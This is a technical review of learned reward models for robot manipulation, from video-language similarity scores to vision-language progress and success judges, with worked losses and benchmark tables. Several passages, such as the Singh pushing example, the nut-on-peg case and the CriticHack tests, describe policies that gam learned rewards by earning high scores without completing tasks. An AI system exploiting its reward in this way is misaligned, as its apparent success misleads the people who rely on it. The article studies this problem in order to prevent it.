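A video-language model scores how well a video matches a sentence, so it needs neither a fixed list of actions nor templates that leave out the objects. A user can write "put a box on a book", and the score for how well the robot's video matches that sentence becomes the reward. Yang and colleagues use this kind of reward.

The change to the network is smaller than it may seem. In the last layer of a typical classifier, the logit for action k is

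zₖ = wₖ · f(v) + bₖ

where f(v) is the list of features that the encoder computes from video v, wₖ is a list of weights for that action, and bₖ is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training on 174 classes produces 174 lists of weights, and the network has none for any other action. In a simple video-language model, a text encoder g computes the weights from a sentence c instead:

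S(v, c) = g(c) · f(v)

The similarity S is in effect a logit for an action the user has just defined. The text encoder produces weights for any sentence, even one unlike every caption in its training data, but those weights are not guaranteed to be good.

The reward is usually S alone, so other sentences don't compete with it as the labels do in a softmax over 174 classes. Softmax is still used in training, which engineers call contrastive. They take N videos with their captions, score every video against every caption and reduce two losses. One loss compares the captions for each video, much like a classifier's cross-entropy loss. The other compares the videos for each caption:

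L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp S(vᵢ, cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp S(vⱼ, cᵢ) ]

This is closer to a reward's job, which is to rank many videos against one sentence. Suppose a network gives two clips these scores:

| | "Closing a drawer" | "Opening a drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of a drawer closing | 9 | 7 |
| Clip of a drawer opening | 10 | 12 |

Each clip's correct caption scores two points higher than the incorrect one, so a classifier with these logits would label both clips correctly, with a loss of 0.13 on each. But a robot told to close the drawer would get a reward of 10 for opening it and 9 for closing it. The loss that compares videos is 1.31 for "Closing a drawer", so training on it would raise the closing clip's score for that caption and lower the opening clip's.

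### One similarity score per episode

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of score as a reward without further training the video-language model. That model was S3D, not CLIP as the name suggests, and other researchers had trained it on HowTo100M, a dataset of short clips of people doing everyday activities, with text descriptions. HowTo100M contains no robot manipulation, but its clips show the action from a third-person view, as most robot simulators do.

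An episode lasts 128 steps. The program reduces the recording to 32 frames, the length S3D trained on, and encodes them as a vector z_v. It also encodes the task description as a vector z_d. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is

r = z_d · z_v

The description can be a sentence or another video, because S3D maps both into the same feature space. When the description is a video, the method is similar to DVD, but it uses a fixed dot product instead of the comparison network that Chen and colleagues had to train on robot clips.

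The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The description's vector is fixed during training, so a robot can increase a positive reward either by matching the description better or by moving in a way that makes the video's vector, z_v, longer. The plain logit has the same weakness.

Sontakke and colleagues first checked whether the scores made sense in Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table. They recorded ten videos of varying quality for each task and correlated the true reward with the video's similarity to each of several sentences. The correct sentence gave the highest correlation for all four tasks they show. Two of these tasks were opening and closing the same green drawer, so the score evidently depended on more than the objects in view.

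They then trained policies with three sentences: "robot closing green drawer", "robot pushing red button" and "robot closing black box". The last was for a task that Meta-World calls closing a door, and it describes how the object looks in the simulator. Users may therefore have to choose words that suit the model.

The policies earned more than twice the true reward of policies trained with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. The result is less impressive because GAIL and AIRL had only one demonstration each, and Sontakke and colleagues say such methods need a lot of data. However, both methods also had access to the simulator's exact state. The published results are average rewards instead of success rates, so they don't show how often the robot finished the task. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best version of each policy,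 and they acknowledge that a person would have to make that choice for a real robot.

*RL-VLM-F* (2024), which presents a different reward method, reran the sentence-only version of RoboCLIP on three Meta-World tasks and found that it performed poorly.

In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen, S3D's features matched the scenes poorly, so Sontakke and colleagues described each task with one video of the robot doing it. The robot learned to move a kettle and to open a sliding cabinet and a hinged one, while the GAIL and AIRL policies generally didn't touch the objects. The robot also copied irrelevant details, because a similarity score rewards everything its video has in common with the demonstration. In the hinged cabinet demonstration, the robot twirled its wrist. The trained robot did the same, missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

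There is little evidence that human clips work as task descriptions. Sontakke and colleagues tested three videos from outside the simulator, but only one showed a real person, opening a fridge in the lab's kitchen. The other two were stock animations of a hand pushing a red button and opening a green drawer, in the same colours as the simulated objects. Policies trained with these videos received two to three times the reward of policies trained with GAIL and AIRL. On harder tasks, robots trained with outside videos or sentences sometimes approached the object but failed to finish the task. Further training with a single robot demonstration, including its recorded actions, then raised their reward by about 200%.

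Using two or four demonstrations instead of one made the reward worse. Adding the dot products for two demonstrations gives z₁ · z_v + z₂ · z_v = (z₁ + z₂) · z_v, so the pair is equivalent to one demonstration whose features are their sum, and there may be no successful attempt with features like that. Sontakke and colleagues also tried CLIP on the last image of each episode, which gave no useful reward. They suggest that a single image lacks information about motion.

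RoboCLIP is still used as a baseline. *MVR* (2026) compares its reward with a version of RoboCLIP that uses ViCLIP, a newer video-language model, instead of S3D.

### A score during the episode

A RoboCLIP policy makes 128 choices per episode, compared with one in *Concept2Robot*. A single score at the end doesn't show which choices helped. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to score the video so far at every step.

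Their model starts from CLIP's image and text encoders. It encodes each of 12 frames separately, then passes the frame features and the sentence through a transformer, which outputs the score. This replaces the dot product, because Alakuijala and colleagues found that encoding the video separately from the sentence lost too much information about whether the robot had completed the task. Contrastive training alone was also not enough, since a network can match many captions to videos just by finding the objects they mention. For successful videos, they therefore added a ranking loss:

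(α/N) Σᵢ Σₜ max( S(first t frames, cᵢ) − S(first t + 1 frames, cᵢ), 0 )

The loss is positive only when the score falls from one frame to the next. If the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the drop from 3 to 2 adds 1 to the sum, and the two rises add nothing. Training therefore produces a score that tends to climb during a successful attempt. A score that climbed with time alone would also satisfy this loss. Failed attempts are useful as counterexamples because they last just as long but must end with a lower score.

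Alakuijala and colleagues tested these choices on 19 scenes, each with videos of a robot reaching for different objects, only one of which was correct. The model gave the correct video the highest score in 60% of scenes when it encoded video and text separately, 80% when it processed them together, and 88% when it was also trained with the ranking loss. With so few scenes, the gain from 80% to 88% is less certain than the gain from 60% to 80%.

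They then used the score to train policies on 25 Meta-World tasks. One version of the critic had trained on recordings from Meta-World, and another on 698,000 captioned episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of real recordings from many laboratories and kinds of robot. Only 0.33% of these episodes show the Sawyer arm that Meta-World simulates. The table gives success rates at the point in training when a hand-written reward would have solved each task. Easy tasks have lower rates because that point comes sooner for them.

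| Reward | 12 easy tasks | 13 hard tasks | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 53% | 62% | 58% |
| Success signal and critic trained on Meta-World | 65% | 91% | 78% |
| Success signal and critic trained on Open X-Embodiment | 54% | 72% | 63% |

With the critic trained on other robots, the robot learned 2.1 times as fast, on average, as with the success signal alone. This average covers only tasks that the robot solved both with and without the critic, so it excludes any task where the critic prevented a solution. Alakuijala and colleagues say that the critic misrepresented a few tasks. Gains of six or seven times on three tasks also raise the average. The success rate rose from 58% to 63%, but this increase is no larger than its statistical uncertainty. The critic seems to transfer from real robots to a simulated one, though better on some tasks than on others.

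The policies also always received the simulator's success signal, with 50 times the weight of the critic's score, so the doubled speed doesn't show that the critic could replace that signal. The critic mainly guided the robot until it first succeeded. On a real robot, a person or another model would have to supply the success signal.

Sentences helped with tasks absent from the critic's training data. Alakuijala and colleagues trained a critic on 40 Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others solvable with a hand-written reward. The average success rate was 72% with the critic, against 41% for the success signal alone and 50% for the success signal combined with a version of RoboCLIP trained further on the same 40 tasks. In another test on unseen tasks, each model had to pick the one successful attempt out of six. The critic was right 80% of the time and RoboCLIP 46%, while guessing would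 give 17%. But the critic's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks, so an open vocabulary doesn't ensure a usable reward for every sentence.

### From similarity scores to written answers

By 2026, action classifiers had almost disappeared from accounts of robot rewards. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey, sort methods into four groups:

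- scoring video with a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed,
- learning from the order of frames or from comparisons between attempts,
- training a large model to answer questions about progress,
- generating a reward as computer code.

The survey describes DVD as a method that takes a complete attempt and a demonstration. It leaves out *Concept2Robot* and RoboCLIP, probably in part because it covers progress during a task and both give one score at the end. Liang and colleagues include RoboCLIP among their 114 methods, but they require each method to have a contribution from CLIP or a later foundation model, which rules out the original *Concept2Robot* classifier.

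The classifier still resembles the methods in the survey's first group. Zhang and colleagues warn that scores from such models are not calibrated measures of progress and often need rescaling or thresholds.

Many newer reward models belong to the third group. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, start from Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and writes text. They train three versions of it, each of which receives a task description and one or more images:

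- The progress model gives a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- The completion model gives 1 if the robot has finished the task and 0 otherwise.
- The contrastive model compares two moments and gives +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is.

A simple program reads the number from the model's written answer. The training labels require no human judgement, because a frame 30% of the way through a successful recording gets a progress label of 0.3. This assumes that robots and people make progress at a steady rate, which is often untrue. The model's answers are also coarse, in steps of 0.1. When Liang and colleagues tested the progress model on moments when the true state of the task changed, its answer stayed the same about three quarters of the time.

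Wu and colleagues used each model as the reward to improve a policy that already succeeded in 55.6% of attempts in ManiSkill3, a simulated benchmark. The progress model did best, raising the rate to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's own reward. The same test gave 57.4% for *Robometer* (2026) and 53.4% for *RoboReward*, two other recent reward models. The differences are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy, so another training run might change the order.

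The results on real robots are clearer. For each of four tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts, scored them with the progress model and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. Total successes rose from 82 to 157 out of 240. Pulling a tissue from a box accounted for 48 of the 75 extra successes, but the policy improved at the other three tasks as well. When the scores came from the original Qwen3-VL, the policy succeeded only 114 times and got worse at two tasks. Its success rate at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, whereas the specialised model's scores raised it to 62%. Training the model on manipulation videos therefore helped, though this comparison doesn't show which videos mattered.

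### How much human video contributes

RoboCLIP's video-language model was trained on videos of human activities, with none of robot manipulation. In the later *Large Reward Models*, 20 of the 24 data sources are real-robot datasets from Open X-Embodiment, two are simulators, and two (HOI4D and EgoDex) are first-person recordings of people handling objects. Human video therefore makes up 8% of the sources, though its share of the training examples may differ.

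Other models differ in whether they train on human video. Alakuijala and colleagues trained their critic only on robot recordings, apart from CLIP's original training, and left human video to future work. *Robometer* uses more than a million trajectories, including kitchen videos of people, added for variety in scenes, and matched recordings of people and robots. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trains on about 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human-centred video.

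Training a model on human video doesn't show that the video helped. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* notes that, in robot learning generally, gains from training on mixed data can't be credited to the human data alone. Wu and colleagues could test the effect of human video by retraining without HOI4D and EgoDex, but they don't report doing so. The data experiments in *RoboReward* vary the examples of failure, not the amount of human video.

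*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test, though its model is older. It extends Value-Implicit Pretraining so that the goal can be a sentence as well as an image. The reward at each step is the change in similarity between the camera image and the sentence. Ma and colleagues started with CLIP and trained it on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of 90,000 captioned first-person clips of people in kitchens, then on robot recordings from the test simulator. They also trained CLIP on the same robot recordings with the same loss, but without the human video. The table shows how often a planner succeeded with each reward.

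| Training after CLIP | Franka Kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.2% |
| Human video | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| Robot recordings | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Human video, then robot recordings | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Human video improved the results in all four comparisons. Added to robot recordings, it raised scores by 5 points in Franka Kitchen and 10 in Meta-World. Most of these figures have published error margins of around five points, so the Franka Kitchen gain could be chance, and the Meta-World gain is suggestive but not conclusive. Robot recordings helped much more; they raised CLIP's scores by 15 and 27 points without any human video. Human video alone was nearly useless in Franka Kitchen, where RoboCLIP had also needed a robot demonstration.

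DVD gained more from human clips, about 20 points in altered scenes, but it had only a few hundred robot clips to learn from. Neither experiment shows how much human video adds to a model that already has hundreds of thousands of robot episodes. CLIP's internet training images must include many people, so even LIV's comparison without EPIC-KITCHENS still involves human data.

Human video may be more useful for teaching a robot how to act than for scoring it. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) says earlier work used first-person human video mainly for rewards and visual features, and criticizes these methods for still relying heavily on robot demonstrations to turn what the camera records into movement. It instead estimates hand movements from the videos and trains the robot's policy on them directly, giving less weight to less reliable estimates.

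## Telling a completed task from a failed attempt

Suppose a robot pushes a drawer shut, but its gripper catches on the handle as the arm pulls back, and the drawer slides open again. Much of the video looks like a person closing a drawer, and "Closing something" may well be the best of the 174 labels for it. But the robot did not complete the task, so a high reward for this attempt would be a false positive.

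A classifier can make this mistake while doing its own job correctly, because its job is to compare labels. If closing and opening are equally common in the training data, then for an ideal classifier

P(closing | clip) / P(opening | clip) = P(clip | closing) / P(clip | opening)

Now suppose the drawer stops halfway. People who film themselves closing a drawer rarely leave it half open, so such a clip might make up one in a million clips of closing and one in a hundred million clips of opening. The ratio is still 100 to 1, so a classifier with only these two labels gives closing a probability of 0.99, even though the drawer is half open and the clip is unlike almost everything in the training data.

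The "pretending to" classes in Something-Something include some deliberate failures, but human video contains few accidental ones. Yang and colleagues argue that a model trained on such video can therefore tell closing a drawer from opening one, but can fail to detect that a drawer is not quite shut or has come open again.

### How a search exploits false positives

Suppose a reward function rewards a share T of completed attempts and a share F of failed ones. If the robot completes the task in a share s of its attempts, its average reward is

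sT + (1 − s)F = F + s(T − F)

If the classifier's errors were random, a robot that succeeded more often would still earn more reward on average, as long as the classifier rewarded successes at a higher rate (T) than failures (F). The errors would only slow learning, though perhaps a great deal early in training. With a success rate (s) of 1%, T = 90% and F = 5%, a hundred attempts produce about one reward for a success and five for failures. Raising F from 5% to 10% would worsen this ratio as much as lowering T from 90% to 45%.

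In experiments, false positives do more harm than missed successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) describes a test that randomly corrupted a correct reward. Learning got sharply worse as the rate of false positives rose, but missed successes did much less damage. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), a simulated agent that received false positives for following instructions did worse than one that received no reward for following them.

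A real reward function accepts some kinds of failure more often than others, and a robot can learn to produce the kind that earns the most. F, the share of failed attempts that the reward function accepts, is an average over all these kinds. Suppose the reward function accepts 90% of completed pushes and 5% of ordinary failures, but accepts every clip in which the arm hides the box. The robot then earns the most by hiding the box. Measuring F on ordinary attempts before training would not reveal this problem, because training changes which attempts the robot makes.

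*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) gives an example with an image classifier trained to recognise a finished task. The robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, but it learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that raised the classifier's success probability to 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The classifier had no training images of that arm position.

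Large vision-language models can fail in the same way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg, using Qwen3-VL's answers as the reward at every step. The robot collected more and more reward but never completed the task. The model's errors on demonstrations of the task help explain this. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg (F), but only 0.6% of those in which it was (T). The robot could therefore expect more reward for failing than for succeeding, even before it found any particular behavior that exploited the model's errors.

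*SOLE-R1* (2026) introduces a reward model of the same name and compares robots' apparent success rate, as judged by the reward, with their true success rate. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed, the apparent rate was usually high and the true rate low. SOLE-R1's failures more often had low rates of both, because its reward was too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models sometimes missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, or gave moderate scores to a gripper that was merely near the object or lined up with it.

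### Using the robot's attempts as negative examples

An obvious remedy is to train the reward function on failures too. Singh points out that a fixed set of failures would have to cover every situation the robot might reach, since the robot can exploit whatever is missing. A method called variational inverse control with events (VICE) instead takes the failures from the robot as it learns. Engineers supply images of the finished task, and training alternates between two steps:

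1. The robot practises, using the classifier's success probability as its reward.
2. The classifier trains to separate the supplied images from images of the robot's latest attempts.

If the robot finds an arm position that fools the classifier, images of that position become negative examples in the next round, and their score falls. With equal numbers of supplied and robot images, the best possible output for an image x is

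D(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + π(x))

where g(x) is how common the image is among the supplied images and π(x) is how common it is among the robot's. An image that only the robot produces gets a score near 0. Once the robot reliably completes the task, its images match the supplied ones and get 0.5, because the classifier now has successes labelled as negatives. The classifier can no longer serve as an absolute test of success, though by then it has done its work.

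The drawback is that each task needs its own classifier and examples. According to Singh, VICE needs thousands of images of success. A later version starts with about 80 and occasionally asks a person to label one of the robot's images as success or failure. With 25 to 75 of these labels, a real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf or drape a cloth over a box in one to four hours. This is modest work for one task, but it loses the main advantage of a human-action classifier, which covers many tasks without any robot data.

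### Sorting failures into groups

Yang and colleagues train Adapt2Reward, a video-language reward model, on failures from a few robot tasks, hoping that what it learns will transfer to other tasks. For example, a gripper that lines up with a drawer but never pushes it resembles one that finds a faucet handle but never turns it. They start with Singularity, a video-language model trained on 17 million human images and videos with text and then on Something-Something. They then train it on batches of eight human clips, eight successful robot clips and eight failed robot clips.

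After each pass through the data, the program sorts each task's failed clips into three groups by spherical k-means. This method scales every clip's features to length one, assigns each clip to the nearest of three centres by angle, moves the centres to fit their clips and repeats. Nobody labels the groups, but those for closing a drawer were easy to interpret. In the first, the arm mostly wandered without touching the drawer. In the second, it closed the drawer and reopened it. In the third, it lined up with the drawer but did not finish closing it.

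Each group then gets a failure prompt, which consists of two learned vectors placed in front of the task's ordinary text. The text encoder receives something like "[failure 2] closing drawer", with trainable numbers in place of the bracketed words.

Two losses use these prompts. Let v be the features of a clip, c those of its task sentence and dₖ those of the task's k-th failure prompt, all scaled to length one. For a successful clip, the loss is

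L_success = −log [ exp(v·c/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(v·cⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(v·dₖ/τ) ) ]

where the first sum covers the sentences in the batch and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the scores compete. The loss falls as the clip moves towards its own sentence and away from the other sentences and the failure prompts. For a failed clip in group m, it is

L_failure = −log [ exp(v·dₘ/τ) / ( exp(v·c/τ) + Σₖ exp(v·dₖ/τ) ) ]

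which falls as the clip moves towards its own failure prompt and away from both the task sentence and the other two prompts. The published versions of both equations lack the minus sign and the logarithm. Minimising them as printed would push each clip away from its correct text, so this must be a slip in the paper and not in the program.

Suppose a clip's scores, after division by τ, are 6 for the task sentence and 5, 3 and 2 for the three failure prompts, and ignore the other sentences. The exponentials are 403, 148, 20 and 7. If the clip is a success, the fraction is 403/579, or 0.70, and the loss is 0.36. If it is a failure from the first group, the fraction is 148/579, or 0.26, and the loss is 1.36, so training changes the network much more than it would for a success.

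The third loss does the aligning of human and robot clips:

L_align = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(v·vₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·vⱼ/τ) ]

P is the set of clips in the batch with the same task sentence as v. The sum in the denominator covers all the human clips and successful robot clips. The total training loss is the equally weighted sum of the three losses.

At test time, the reward is the clip's similarity to the task sentence. A new task has no failure prompts, so the prompts used in training can help only through what they taught the video encoder. The training losses require each failed clip to match its failure prompt better than the task sentence, but no term directly requires it to match the task sentence less well than a successful clip does. Suppose a success scores 6 with the task sentence and 4 with the nearest failure prompt, while a failure scores 7 with the task sentence and 9 with its failure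 prompt. Considering only these two scores, both clips have a low loss of 0.13, yet the failure would get the higher reward.

### Failure prompts against plain success-or-failure training

A more direct method trains on the success label itself, with binary cross-entropy:

L_binary = −Σᵢ [ rᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−vᵢ·cᵢ)). The published equation mistakenly has 1 − log pᵢ in place of log(1 − pᵢ). Yang and colleagues worry that, with so few robot clips, this loss would make the model favour successes that look like those in its training data and reject everything else.

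In the paper's tests, training with failure prompts generalised better than training with binary cross-entropy. On a task without robot data, the binary version gave high rewards to failed attempts, while the version with failure prompts separated them from successes. But the comparison may have been unfair to the binary version. The features have length one, so vᵢ·cᵢ lies between −1 and 1, and pᵢ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. Engineers usually multiply the similarity by a learned constant so that the probabilities can approach 0 and 1. If the program followed the printed formula, the binary version could never assign a probability near 0 or 1, so it could not have become overconfident.

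The main results come from rerunning the DVD experiments with four target tasks and no robot clips of those tasks. LIV, the reward model trained on kitchen videos, had the same human clips and successful robot clips, but no clips of failed attempts.

| Training data | Adapt2Reward | LIV |
|---|---|---|
| Robot clips of three other tasks | 29.9% | 27.6% |
| With 3 human tasks | 44.7% | 36.3% |
| With 6 human tasks | 69.3% | 38.8% |
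| With 9 human tasks | 67.0% | 39.0% |

Failed robot clips alone are evidently not enough. Without human clips in this stage of training, Adapt2Reward did slightly worse than the plain action classifier, which scored 33.8%, but with clips from six human tasks it did about twice as well as the classifier. The human clips may help by keeping the model from forgetting actions that the three robot tasks don't show.

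The 69.3% success rate is probably somewhat too high an estimate. It was measured with failure prompts two vectors long, while one vector gave 60.8% and four gave 63.3%. There is no obvious reason for two vectors to work much better than one or four, so part of the difference may be luck in training. Even 61% would be well above the 40% that DVD reached with nine human tasks.

Adapt2Reward mostly beat the classifier on the 68 simulated tasks, and its policies there also worked better with some unfamiliar objects. For example, they succeeded in 99% of attempts to push a cup from left to right, compared with 88% for the classifier. These gains can't be attributed to the failed clips alone, because Adapt2Reward also had object names and successful robot clips.

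The method needs 560 robot clips for each task, half of them successes and half failures. Results were clearly worse with 100 clips and only slightly better with 1,000. At ten seconds per clip, recording 560 clips on a physical arm takes about an hour and a half, not counting resets, and someone must also label them. In the simulator, the true reward was used to label the clips and to train a policy whose near misses supplied some of the failures. Combining near misses with random movements worked better than using either alone, so recording only an untrained arm would take less effort but give worse results.

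### Making failures out of successful clips

Researchers with large collections of successful video can create failure examples from it instead of staging them, most simply by cutting clips short. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues did this in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), using Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. Annotators had marked when each object began to change, as well as a moment before and a moment after. Du and colleagues treated the start of the change as the point of success and used the frames before the first mark as a failure. They then trained Flamingo, a 2022 vision-language model, to answer questions such as whether the person had successfully scooped the ice cream.

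The model was right on 99% of its training clips but only 62% of clips from new videos. Without this training it got 50%, the same as guessing, and four worked examples raised that to 52%. An accuracy of 62% is little use for a reward. If the model misjudged successes and failures at the same rate and a robot succeeded in one attempt in ten, only about 15% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes. The failure clips were also easier to classify than the word "failure" suggests, because they showed scenes where the action had not yet happened, not people trying and failing.

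The same approach worked much better where data was plentiful and the scene stayed the same. With 101,789 human-labelled recordings of a real arm inserting and removing gears, the model reached 94% to 96% accuracy on insertion and 82% to 87% on removal. Du and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. This rule would reject the reopened drawer, provided the model can tell an open drawer from a closed one. But in a simulated house with tasks absent from training, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with about 88% for people.

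*RoboReward* creates training examples of partial success and failure from successful robot recordings in Open X-Embodiment. One program cuts a recording so that it ends partway through the task. Another keeps the whole video but writes a different instruction for it. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. A vision-language model checks each result against a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met) and discards doubtful cases. The training data also includes attempts from RoboArena, a set of real policy tests with natural failures and scores from people.

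The developers trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 scored examples. On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger version's scores were off by 0.67 on average. This was the smallest average error among 22 models, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.89 for the original 8-billion-parameter model, though the comparison predates the models of 2026. The larger version's errors varied between robots and averaged 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

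Removing the artificial failures from the smaller model's training data seems at first to show that they are essential.

| Training data | Average error, all tests | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened clips | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |

An error of 1.45 is worse than always answering 3, which would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. But most of the test examples come from the same programs that made the artificial failures, so a model trained without those failures is tested on an unfamiliar kind of example. Training on artificial failures made no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. However, RoboArena uses only one type of robot, and the model had trained on other RoboArena attempts, so artificial failures might still help with real failures on other robots.

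Average error also gives overrating and underrating the same weight. Giving a useless attempt a 5 counts the same as giving a perfect attempt a 1, although the first mistake does more harm in training.

Practice on a real arm gives better evidence. *RoboReward* reports success over 20 trials per task, starting from the same policy each time.

| Reward during practice | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
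|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

Playing part of a clip backwards can show a drawer closing and then reopening, which shortening the clip or changing its instruction cannot do. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays a successful video up to a random frame i and then rewinds it for k frames. The target score rises to i/T, where T is the length of the full video, and then falls by 1/T with each rewound frame. A robot that grasps a cup then appears to let it go, and the model learns to lower its score when progress is undone.

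Without rewinding, the rank correlation between the model's ordering of failures, near misses and successes and the correct order fell from 0.82 to 0.56 on unfamiliar simulated tasks. With rewinding, an hour of practice raised a real two-armed robot's average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. But a person still had to signal each success, and reversed videos of successes don't show some failures, such as a gripper missing the handle.

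### Comparing whole attempts

The progress made in a failed attempt is hard to score. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder but drops it on the table, scores of 0.2 and 0.7 are both defensible. It is much easier to see that a successful attempt was better. *Robometer* trains on such comparisons, so it can use failed recordings that nobody has scored.

The model starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and receives an instruction with two videos. It predicts which video does the task better, and for each frame of the first video it also predicts progress and whether the task is complete. Training adds the three losses. The loss for the comparison is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the better video. The pairs come from three sources:

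- a successful attempt and a worse one at the same task,
- two attempts at different tasks, of which only one fits the instruction,
- a clip played normally and the same clip partly rewound.

The correct progress for a video of the wrong task is zero throughout, however skilful the movement. Each video in a pair is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

*Robometer* separates the effects of comparison and failed data in a test on robots and scenes outside the training set. The middle column gives the correlation between score and time in successful videos. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation for ordering failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

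| Training | Score rises during successes | Correct order of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.31 would mean the model ordered 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 would mean 82%. The middle column hardly changes, so a test that uses only successful videos would have missed the improvement.

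When a real robot arm practiced putting a bowl on a table using Robometer's reward, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes. With the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model, it rose to 55%. With 20 trials each, the gap between the two would appear by chance about one time in twelve. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on the pot, Robometer reached 70% while RoboReward stayed at 20%, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. RoboReward often gave a score of five out of five when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the program ended the attempt as a success and reinforced the mistake.

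Robometer was also better at telling failures from successes in 100 recordings, 30 of them successes. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. The scores apparently measure how well a model finds the successes, because a model that labelled nearly everything a failure scored close to zero on most tasks. Labelling every attempt a success would give a score of about 0.46.

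Robots can still exploit Robometer. *CriticHack* (2026) tests this by training a policy with Robometer as the reward on a drawer task with a distracting object. All five training runs raised the success rate, but they also raised the share of attempts in which the robot acted on the wrong object. Five runs with the true reward raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. The difference in wrong-object failures was 9.2 percentage points (p = 0.008). This is the lowest p-value possible in a two-sided comparison of five runs with five, so every Robometer run must have come out worse than every run with the true reward. Three runs with RoboReward's larger model also increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

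In one set of attempts, a success test that *CriticHack* examines accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of real successes, so it was again more likely to accept this kind of failure than a success. Training with pairs of different tasks was meant to prevent this error, and it evidently made the error less common without eliminating it. Opening the wrong drawer looks much more like the correct action than a random clip of another task does.

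### Accepting fewer successes to avoid false positives

Since false positives do more harm than missed successes, a stricter test can make a better reward even if it is less accurate overall. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies partly on generated video, uses a simple test of this kind. Its reward model classifies each attempt as a success or not, but it answered "yes" too often, so an attempt counts as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This threshold greatly reduced false positives in 40 hand-labelled attempts.

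A higher threshold can't help if the model confidently misunderstands the task. Demo2Reward, the method of Gumbsch and colleagues, changes the question instead. It needs three to ten successful demonstrations, in which a person or the simulator has marked the frames where the task is complete. The program cuts every demonstration at each frame, which gives many clips that end before success and some that end after it. One vision-language model judges the clips, and a second reads its mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the new instruction if it raises

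O = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

Each instruction is scored as TNR + 0.01 × TPR, where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. Lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as accepting every finished clip instead of none. An instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" would score 1.00, close to the perfect 1.01. The search tends to get stuck there, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times for 100 steps each and keep the best result. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours, and none of the models need retraining.

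| Simulated task | False positives before | After | Successes accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

In the last row, the new instruction rejects 93% of the finished clips, and if errors were random it would reduce the difference between T and F from 32 points to 7. Yet the robot learned the task better with it. The old instruction probably accepted many more of the robot's real failures than the 1.4% measured on the demonstrations.

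For the same reason, the zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look. They come from the same clips that the program used to choose the instruction, and every unfinished clip is the early part of a success. The search never tested videos of failed attempts, such as a robot dropping the can beside the container.

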